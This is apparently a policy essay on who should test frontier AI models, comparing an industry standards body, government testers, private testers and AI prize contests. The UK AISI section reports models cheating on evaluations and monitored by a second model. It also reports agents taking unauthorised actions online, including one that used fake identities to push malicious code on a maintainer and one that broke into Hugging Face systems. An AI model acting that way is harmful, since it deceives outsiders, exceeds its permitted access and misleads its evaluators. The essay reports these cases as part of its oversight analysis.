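### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

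A permanent organisation could cover more companies. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He had proposed an AI counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

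Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Li Jia (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn, lists four planned functions:

1. Support tests of models by outside organisations before release.
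2. Set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. Spell out how companies should carry out the safety commitments they have already made voluntarily.
4. Certify independent auditors.

By late September the companies had not decided whether the body would run tests itself, who could join, or how it would divide the work with the US government's testing centre. They had not set out its enforcement powers either, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

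The companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Li attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Both accounts could be true. According to Li, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

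The working group had discussed several well-known people for senior positions but had not yet approached all of them. One was Arati Prabhakar, who directed DARPA from 2012 to 2017 and later advised President Biden on science. Another was Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. Christiano knows the subject well, but the position would involve setting standards for OpenAI, so the body would need firm rules about when an adviser must step aside.

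The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. US law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that FINRA expels generally can't stay in business. An AI developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling its models unless customers stopped buying them or a government banned the sales.

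### Whether companies should run it

Hassabis and OpenAI support self-regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called on companies to coordinate testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the companies had been discussing a joint body before his appeal.

Engineers at AI companies have seen how models fail during training and know which weaknesses are hard to detect. They also have access to unfinished versions, internal records and each model's safeguards, much of which outsiders can see only with permission.

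The last issue is speed. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, argued in August 2026 that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of approval. In Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), he calls instead for a flexible structure in which companies and the government exchange information. The 48-hour figure is an exaggeration, but slow approval is a real problem. Developers have typically replaced their top-rated models every three and a half months, so a test that took a year to approve would miss several generations.

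Companies can help run a common test without controlling the result. DARPA hired contractors to plan and run much of its race but made the final decisions itself. Similarly, the organiser of an AI test could borrow company engineers and require access to models, while people with no stake in the companies chose the tasks and published the scores.

Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Stan also lists Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among its critics. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating new institutions that don't solve the problem.

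Others in the industry fear the new body could become a barrier to competitors. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. They would avoid the initial cost of testing but have little say over standards that could apply to them later. The Standards Authority would set the thresholds that decide which models need evaluation, so its three founders could influence when a rival had to start paying for testing.

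The fixed cost of testing also weighs more heavily on small companies. A $2 million evaluation would be a trivial expense for Anthropic but might take up much of a small developer's research budget. The organiser could charge fees in proportion to revenue, or test small developers for free, without lowering the safety standard.

The best reason to involve companies is their expertise, but their conflict of interest is a stronger reason than any other not to let them make the final decisions. A board made up mostly of outsiders would partly address this conflict, though it would help much less if the three founders supplied all the money and could withdraw it.

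### Competition law

Competitors that write rules together can also violate the US Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept joint safety standards, but two Supreme Court cases show how companies can misuse them.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a company executive who sat on one of the society's committees helped produce a letter suggesting that a competitor's boiler control was unsafe. The court held the society itself liable. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving a plastic alternative. The court refused to protect the steel maker that was sued from antitrust liability.

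An AI standards body could run into either problem if its founders kept out a competitor or failed its model on weak grounds. Published criteria, votes for outsiders and a right of appeal would reduce the risk. A 2004 US law limits the damages standards bodies face if they follow an open and balanced process and notify the government, but it doesn't protect the companies taking part.

FINRA has stronger protection from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court let an antitrust claim proceed after the exchange had cut off a broker's telephone connections without a hearing, partly because no regulator could review that decision. A Standards Authority without government oversight would be similarly exposed to such claims.

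The legal risk also depends on what companies do with the results. The risk is fairly low if they share a test and each company draws its own conclusions. It is higher if they agree to delay every model that fails, because the agreement restricts what competitors sell. Legal caution therefore conflicts with safety, since companies can ignore a test that doesn't oblige them to act. A government could resolve the conflict by requiring the delay itself or by passing a law that allows companies to agree on one.

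### Government testers

The UK government has tested frontier models since 2023 through what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI writes and runs its own tests and publishes some of the results, but it relies on developers for access to unreleased models.

UK AISI has also studied whether models cheat during evaluations by going beyond the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. A second AI model read each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions, and labelled any cheating. The researchers checked this monitor against examples they had identified by hand. Because the monitor can miss cheating, they treat their figures as minimum estimates.

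The institute also disclosed in August 2026 that, in its own testing, agents powered by Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities and pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to Nextgov. DARPA could stop a vehicle that left its course, but these agents reached people who had not agreed to take part. An organiser of AI tests therefore needs better containment as well as independence. Companies have the same problem. In July, an OpenAI agent undergoing a security test broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

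The main US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the centre's predecessor test their models, and other developers joined later. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

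The centre has far more experience than any new industry body would have, but it has lost some of its independence and openness. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), released in June by the office of Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Budd argued that publication helps companies and researchers, and pointed to the centre's earlier work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In November the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the centre had also begun reporting informally to a White House office.

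The centre still publishes a little. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on its draft guidance about evaluation methods. Such guidance is useful to other testers, but the public can't learn from it how a particular model performed.

In October, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI, published the DualChem benchmark through a partnership with the centre. The benchmark should help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops competing models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. The stake doesn't show that the benchmark favours Meta, but an organiser should disclose such ties and have someone else check the questions.

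A separate NIST programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, is closer to DARPA's model. NIST describes it as a neutral third party that tests models on hidden data and publishes a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. In a July 2026 overview, NIST (2026) says that anyone who accepts the rules may submit a model, and that testing is first come, first served. But the programme began with three tests and results from a single model, so it could not yet compare competitors.

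### The classified cyber benchmark

The US government has also set up a secret test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. It stems from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified benchmark and a threshold.
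2. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
4. The government and developers together choose the partners that get early access, to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order says that this part of it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A developer can therefore refuse early access, but the NSA can still apply the label without its consent. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA makes the decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The NSA would probably need the developer's help to test an unreleased model,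 but it could test one already on sale without that help.

A related objection is that the same agency helps set the standard and then judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this arrangement leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

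DARPA also set the standard and judged the entrants, and few people objected. But anyone could read its rules beforehand, and everyone could see which vehicles finished. Outsiders can't check the cyber benchmark or its results. Some secrecy is justified, because attackers could learn from the tasks and developers could train models on them. Outside assessors with security clearances would preserve that secrecy and still catch some mistakes. But the proposed centres depend on government sponsors, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the agencies whose work they checked.

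The NSA also has interests of its own because, like DARPA, it wants to use what it tests. Its deputy director said in August, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The agency was already trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos model while the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over restrictions on military use. DARPA was not in court with any of the teams it judged. There is no evidence that the legal dispute has affected any test, but Anthropic can't inspect the benchmark to check.

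The testing framework has also stayed largely secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials completed it by the August deadline. The White House still had not published it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). After a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, the administration agreed that month on terms for releasing documents but then declined to hand over key ones, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information). The deputy director's remarks in August did not establish that any company had begun supplying models through the programme.

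The White House also excluded open-weight models. That leaves a serious gap, because a test before release is more valuable when a company cannot withdraw the model afterward.

### Testers that need no permission

Private testers can avoid many of these problems by testing models that are already on sale. Artificial Analysis, for example, chooses which models to include in its index, tests them and publishes the scores. A tester with ordinary paid access doesn't need the developer to sign up for the test, so a company can't avoid a bad result by declining.

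A developer could still cut off a tester's access, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's general access to Claude. Private testers also usually get access to a model only after customers do, and they cannot make the developer fix anything. A tester that sells services to developers would have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them.

The table compares who holds each of the four powers.

| Arrangement | Sets the task | Admits entrants | Runs the test | Publishes the result |
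|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 race | DARPA | DARPA | DARPA | DARPA, for every starter |
| 2025 cross-tests | Each company for its rival | The two companies | Each company | Both companies |
| Planned Standards Authority | The new body | Undecided | Outside testers, perhaps also the body | Undecided |
| UK AISI | AISI | AISI and developers, by agreement | AISI | AISI, in part |
| US cyber benchmark | NSA and other agencies | NSA director applies the label; developers choose whether to give early access | Government | Government shares results "as appropriate" |
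| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | NIST and data suppliers | NIST, with open entry | NIST | NIST |
| Artificial Analysis's index | Artificial Analysis, by choosing the benchmarks | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis |

Artificial Analysis formally comes closest to DARPA because it holds all four powers. But DARPA could inspect a vehicle before the race, stop it during the race and require its builders to describe how it worked. A private tester can do the equivalent with an AI model only if the developer agrees.

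### When a leading developer stays out

The 2005 race could succeed without every strong robotics team, because DARPA mainly wanted to know whether any vehicle could finish. A ranking of frontier models is much less useful if one of the leading companies is missing. The other companies also then have a reason to leave, because they pay for testing and risk an embarrassing result while their competitor does neither.

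In theory, customers can reverse that incentive by assuming the worst about developers that stay out of the test. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument separately in 1981. Suppose five developers know their models would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a safety test. Customers don't know the scores, and assume that any developer outside the test would get the average score of all those outside it.

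1. If nobody enters, customers assume that every model would score 70. The developers with 90 and 80 gain by entering.
2. The average of the other three is 60, so the developer with 70 enters.
3. The average of the last two is 55, so the developer with 60 enters too. Customers can then work out that the remaining model is the worst.

The result changes if testing is expensive. If entering costs the equivalent of 8 points, the developer with 60 stays out, because it would gain only 5. Customers may also give the test little attention, or assume that a famous company must be safe. The argument therefore works best when testing is cheap and the organiser clearly lists who declined.

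If a developer refuses to take part, an organiser can still buy ordinary access to the model after release and publish a score, as private testers do. It can download an open-weight model without asking, so developers of those models are the least able to avoid a test. Neither approach helps if the purpose is to find a dangerous ability before release, so in that case someone has to penalise developers that refuse.

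Large customers could press developers to take a common test by buying only from those that do. The US government is in a good position to try this because it buys AI models for many agencies. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when it pressed the company to relax its safeguards, so a government can also use its buying power to weaken safety. Customers might also be unwilling to give up the best model available if its developer refused the test.

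Congress could give an organiser firmer authority. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a draft bill in July with a section on "enabling" the testing of frontier models before public release. A law would have to require testing as well as enable it to bind a developer that refuses. It would also need to specify who can delay a release after a failed test, and give the developer a quick way to appeal.

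## Later prize contests for AI systems

Since 2023, organisers have run several prize contests in which the entrants are AI systems. They offer more direct evidence than the 2005 race on whether its format suits AI and which companies will accept an organiser's rules. Three have much in common with that race: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the ARC Prize for solving unfamiliar puzzles, and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize.

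### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran a contest for AI systems that could find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Hospitals, utilities and banks depend on such software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the contest's design in *SoK*. They had the organisers' records and the code of all seven finalists, but several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

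At the semifinal in August 2024, the organisers cut the field from 42 teams to seven, each of which won $2 million and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024). Three unscored practice rounds followed, each with more tasks and larger budgets than the last. In 2005 the Speedway trials had served as both rehearsal and selection, so a fault there could eliminate a team. The practice rounds let teams and organisers find faults without that risk, and Zhang and colleagues credit the rounds with preventing failures in the final.

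The final took place in August 2025. The systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 tasks drawn from real software projects, and their builders could not intervene. Every team had the same budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, whereas DARPA had not limited teams' budgets in 2005.

The organisers hid flaws in the projects for the systems to find. To avoid contamination, they wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old flaws. Eight projects contained no planted flaws, so a system could score there only by finding a real one.

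Points depended on how useful a result would be to the people who maintain the software, and on how quickly it arrived.

| Result | Points if immediate | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A repair that removes the flaw and leaves the software working | 6 | 3 |
| Proof that a flaw exists | 2 | 1 |
| A correct verdict on someone else's report of a flaw | 1 | 0.5 |

A team could earn up to 7 more points by correctly linking its findings about one flaw, but a wrong link turned the reward into a penalty. Inaccurate submissions also lowered a team's score on a task. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one right half the time lost 6%, and one right 40% of the time lost 13%. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, believed its accuracy had decided its place, though it wrote this before the organisers released the data.

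DARPA corrected one scoring rule between the rounds. In the semifinal, a system could submit a repair only for a flaw it had found itself, which disadvantaged systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against the proofs from all seven teams.

Team Atlanta won $4 million in the final, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Including the semifinal awards, the seven teams received $22.5 million. Team Atlanta received about a quarter of that total, and the last-placed team received $2 million.

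Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part as suppliers. Each gave the finalists $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per team, along with technical support, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft provided cloud credits for the semifinal, as well as expert advice. None of the four companies was a finalist, although Samsung's research division belonged to Team Atlanta. It would have been hard for a supplier to compete fairly, because it would have known its own model better than any rival could.

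### What the final produced

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it, so some accounts still include lower percentages.

This improvement is as hard to explain as the one between 2004 and 2005. The language models had improved, the weaker teams had gone, the remaining teams had $2 million each, and the tasks and scoring had changed. The contest surely helped, since it paid people to build these systems, but the two sets of percentages don't show how much.

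The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied repairs for 11 real flaws. These results are better evidence of practical value than the results on planted flaws, because the organisers had no part in making the real flaws findable. The software's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18 flaws.

DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per task. The agency's slides, reproduced in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, define a task as a successful submission of any kind, so the work of seven teams on one flaw could count many times. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 repairs of planted and real flaws. A finished repair therefore cost far more than $152, although one system working alone would have spent less, since the teams duplicated one another's work.

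The teams used about 38% of the money available for computing and models, so a larger budget would probably not have changed much. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits spent the most on language models. Theori spent roughly half as much as either and came third.

All seven finalists had to release their systems under an open-source licence. Four did so on the day of the results, and DARPA promised that the other three, along with the contest's data, would follow within weeks. Zhang and colleagues have since used the code to compare all seven systems in detail, but in February 2026 they still described the organisers' full database as awaiting release.

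This is much more than DARPA required in 2005, when teams only had to write a general paper. However, the rule covered only the software that teams built around the language models, and the models stayed closed. Anyone who runs a winning system with the models it was designed for still has to pay the companies that own them.

Releasing a tool doesn't ensure that anyone uses it, and the final's figures don't measure how many maintainers later used the tools. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for teams that integrated their systems into important software, whereas the 2005 prize didn't depend on later use.

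### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize uses a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began. In ARC-AGI-2, a system is given a few examples of a coloured grid changing according to an unstated rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organiser's technical report, people with no training can solve every task. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover the goal as well as the rules.

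Entrants upload their systems to Kaggle, which runs them on hidden puzzles. ARC Prize sets three conditions that matter here:

- The system has no internet access while it runs, which rules out models such as GPT and Claude that customers reach through a company's servers.
- It has to run on limited hardware within a limited time.
- Entrants must make their own code and methods public before they receive their official private scores, and any other software they use must be open source too.

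The last condition is stricter than any in the AI Cyber Challenge, because entrants give away their work before they know whether they have won.

According to *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), entries were limited to 12 hours on four modest graphics processors for ARC-AGI-2 and nine hours on a single larger one for ARC-AGI-3. To fit an open Chinese model with 176 billion parameters within these limits, Frieder had to remove parts of it and store the rest at much lower precision. The system also ran on Codex, OpenAI's open-source software for AI agents. It scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards.

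In 2025 the contest drew 1,455 teams, and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24%, costing $0.20 per task (ARC Prize). Nobody claimed the Grand Prize, which required 85%. A year later 8,466 teams entered across the two tests (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, reached 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Three other teams passed 85%, and the four shared a $150,000 bonus. Chen received about $450,000 in all.

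Better open models, which entrants could download for free, must explain part of that jump, but the methods had improved as well. One entry with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is well above the winning score of 2025, although the public and private puzzles differ.

The money for ARC-AGI-3 combined several of the payment rules that economists have studied. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* divides $850,000 as follows:

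- $700,000 for the first system to score 100%, carried over to the next year if nobody does.
- $75,000 for the top five, with $40,000 going to first place.
- $75,000 in milestone prizes, half in June and half in September, for the best entries whose makers had already released them.

Tufa Labs won the June milestone with a small open model that played the games by writing and running programs (ARC Prize). Its rivals then had four months to study the method before the final deadline, yet Tufa Labs also won the final ranking, with 72.56%. This is only one case, but it shows that an entrant can disclose its method early and keep its lead. The $700,000 remains unclaimed.

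### Frontier models outside the contest

To compete for that money, OpenAI would have to release its leading model under an open-source licence and upload it to Kaggle, which its rival Google owns. The model would also have to run on one graphics processor. Anthropic would face the same conditions, and $700,000 is very little compared with its revenue. The rules are enough to explain why these companies stayed out, whatever they think of having their models compared.

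ARC Prize also tests frontier models, using a separate set of hidden games and offering no prize. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes on its moves.

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter uses the company's own system, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. The scores below come from Faisal, except GPT-6 Astra's, which come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

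| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No figure |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before these results. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported much higher scores for GPT-5.6 Sol when the model ran with OpenAI's own harness. Five weeks later, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results with both harnesses. In 2005, no team could have driven the course again under its own conditions and reported a second finishing time.

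OpenAI had a reasonable point, since its customers can use the same two settings. The standard harness is better for comparing models on equal terms, while the adapter is closer to what a customer can buy. Publishing both results gives readers more information than publishing either alone, but it also allows two different models to be advertised as first.

The contest entries are far cheaper to run than the frontier developers' systems. If the single processor rents for $2 an hour, Tufa Labs' nine hours would cost $18, about a thousandth of the $18,817 spent on GPT-6 Astra's best run. The two systems played different hidden games, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the contest has encouraged efficiency that the frontier developers had less reason to pursue.

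The score rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months, but the prize money can't have directly motivated the developers of closed models, which were ineligible for it. A difficult public test with a respected organiser may have been enough incentive, or the models may have improved for unrelated reasons and scored higher as a result.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

XTX Markets, a trading company, created the AIMO Prize to encourage open AI models that can solve problems like those in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Its $5 million Grand Prize is for the first AI model to match a gold medallist in a contest that the organisers have approved. Smaller progress prizes run on Kaggle, where each system has a few hours to solve 50 hidden problems.

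For the first of these, in 2024, AIMO Prize divided $253,952 among the top five teams. The remaining $794,000 or so would go to the first team to solve 47 of 50 problems on both the public and the private leaderboard. Each leaderboard used its own hidden problems, as is usual on Kaggle. To receive any money, a team had to publish its code, method, data and model parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model).

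ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* reports that the contest had 1,401 participants, 392 of whom had never entered a Kaggle contest. DARPA had also hoped to attract newcomers with its prize contest. Team Numina, with support from the AI company Hugging Face, won $131,072. Nobody reached a score of 47, and by the third contest the reward for doing so had doubled to $1,589,248.

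A team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won the second contest. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, the team submitted a model each evening and waited five hours for the score, and colleagues in other time zones then spent the day improving it. The third contest limited models to roughly the size of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. By 1 December 2025 the best entry had solved 38 of 50 problems, according to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a thread on a forum for users of the Lean proof checker. Wizwand's *AIMO*, a page that collects benchmark results, gives the winning score as 46. A single entry on such a page is weak evidence, but if it is right, the winner missed the larger prize by one problem.

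OpenAI was involved in the third contest through its model gpt-oss-120b. For example, *Solving International Mathematical Olympiad with GPT-OSS-120B (AIMO3)* (cyberzzhhss) describes a solver that combines the model with extra checks on each answer. In June 2026, the organisers excluded even that kind of involvement by announcing a contest open only to three families of fully open models, whose makers publish their training data and code as well as the parameters (AIMO Prize, 2026). Experts grade written proofs of six problems. The stricter rule on models lets outsiders check for contamination, which they can't do with gpt-oss-120b, but it moves the contest further from the models most people use.

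### The contests side by side

| | 2005 race | AI Cyber Challenge | ARC Prize | AIMO Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who entered | Universities, companies and amateurs | Universities and security companies, with 42 teams in the semifinal | Individuals, small laboratories and NVIDIA staff, with 8,466 teams in 2026 | Individuals, small groups and NVIDIA staff, with 1,161 teams in 2024 |
| What was hidden | The route, until two hours before the start | The planted flaws | The test puzzles and games | The test problems |
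| Limits on resources | None on budgets | Equal budgets for computing and models | Fixed hardware and time, no internet | Fixed hardware and time, limits on models |
| What teams had to release | A general paper | The finalists' full systems, but not the language models | Code and methods, before private scores | Code, methods, data and model parameters |
| How the money was divided | $2 million to the winner | $2 million to each finalist, then three prizes | Ranked, shared and milestone prizes, with $700,000 for a perfect score | Ranked prizes, with a larger sum for 47 of 50 |
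| Part played by frontier developers | None existed | Supplied models and advice | Organiser scored their models outside the contest | OpenAI's open model served as raw material |
| What was learned | Several vehicles could cross 132 miles of desert | AI systems could find and repair real flaws without help | Small offline systems could solve ARC-AGI-2, and the harness can change a score by 30 points or more | Open models improved under tight limits, but the top target proved very hard |

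All three AI contests kept DARPA's combination of a known task and hidden test material but dropped the single prize. They also required more openness than DARPA had in 2005. That requirement seems to have kept frontier developers away, although thousands of smaller teams still entered.

### Whether frontier developers compete

On this evidence, frontier developers supply or sponsor prize contests more often than they compete in them under binding rules. But the sample is only three contests, and the rules of two excluded closed models. The companies' absence is therefore weak evidence of whether they would enter a contest that let them keep their models secret.

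The IMO itself is a better test of that. It offers AI companies no prize money and doesn't require them to publish their models or use the organiser's hardware. Since 2025, its organisers have had official graders mark AI companies' solutions to each year's new problems.

The strongest counterexample is Google's 2025 entry. Google is a frontier developer, its model solved five of the six problems within the time allowed for students, and IMO coordinators graded the answers. Demis Hassabis, quoted by Willison, said Google waited to announce its result because the IMO board had asked AI companies to let the students have their recognition first. OpenAI's model also solved five problems, but the company announced its score earlier and, according to GDN Online, did not officially enter.

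Google faced weaker rules than entrants in a Kaggle contest, because it ran its model itself. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, the organisers could not confirm how much computing power either company had used or whether people had helped the models. DARPA had a crew follow every vehicle to settle such questions.

NVIDIA has accepted much stricter rules. Its researchers won the second AIMO contest, and they won the 2025 ARC Prize with a small model they had adapted for the task (NVIDIA). *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's official entry in the 2026 IMO, which scored 30 of 42 points, one above the cut-off for gold. NVIDIA then released the trained models, data and code. But its models are not among the most capable, and it earns most of its money by selling chips to other developers.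 Giving away a good model may even help it sell more chips, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic would be giving away its main product.

NVIDIA's entry also shows the value of outside judging. The company's own checking system estimated the score at about 32, and a separate panel of AI models gave a similar estimate. Both overrated two proofs that earned one point each from the official graders. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the AI judges shared a blind spot, which the company could not have found by using more AI judges.

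Participation grew in 2026 even though there was still no prize. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported full marks at the IMO, and Xiaohongshu said its score came from the official judging process (The Standard). Companies will evidently submit to an independent grader when the event is famous and they can keep control of their models. None of the frontier developers in these contests let an organiser run its best closed model on the organiser's machines.
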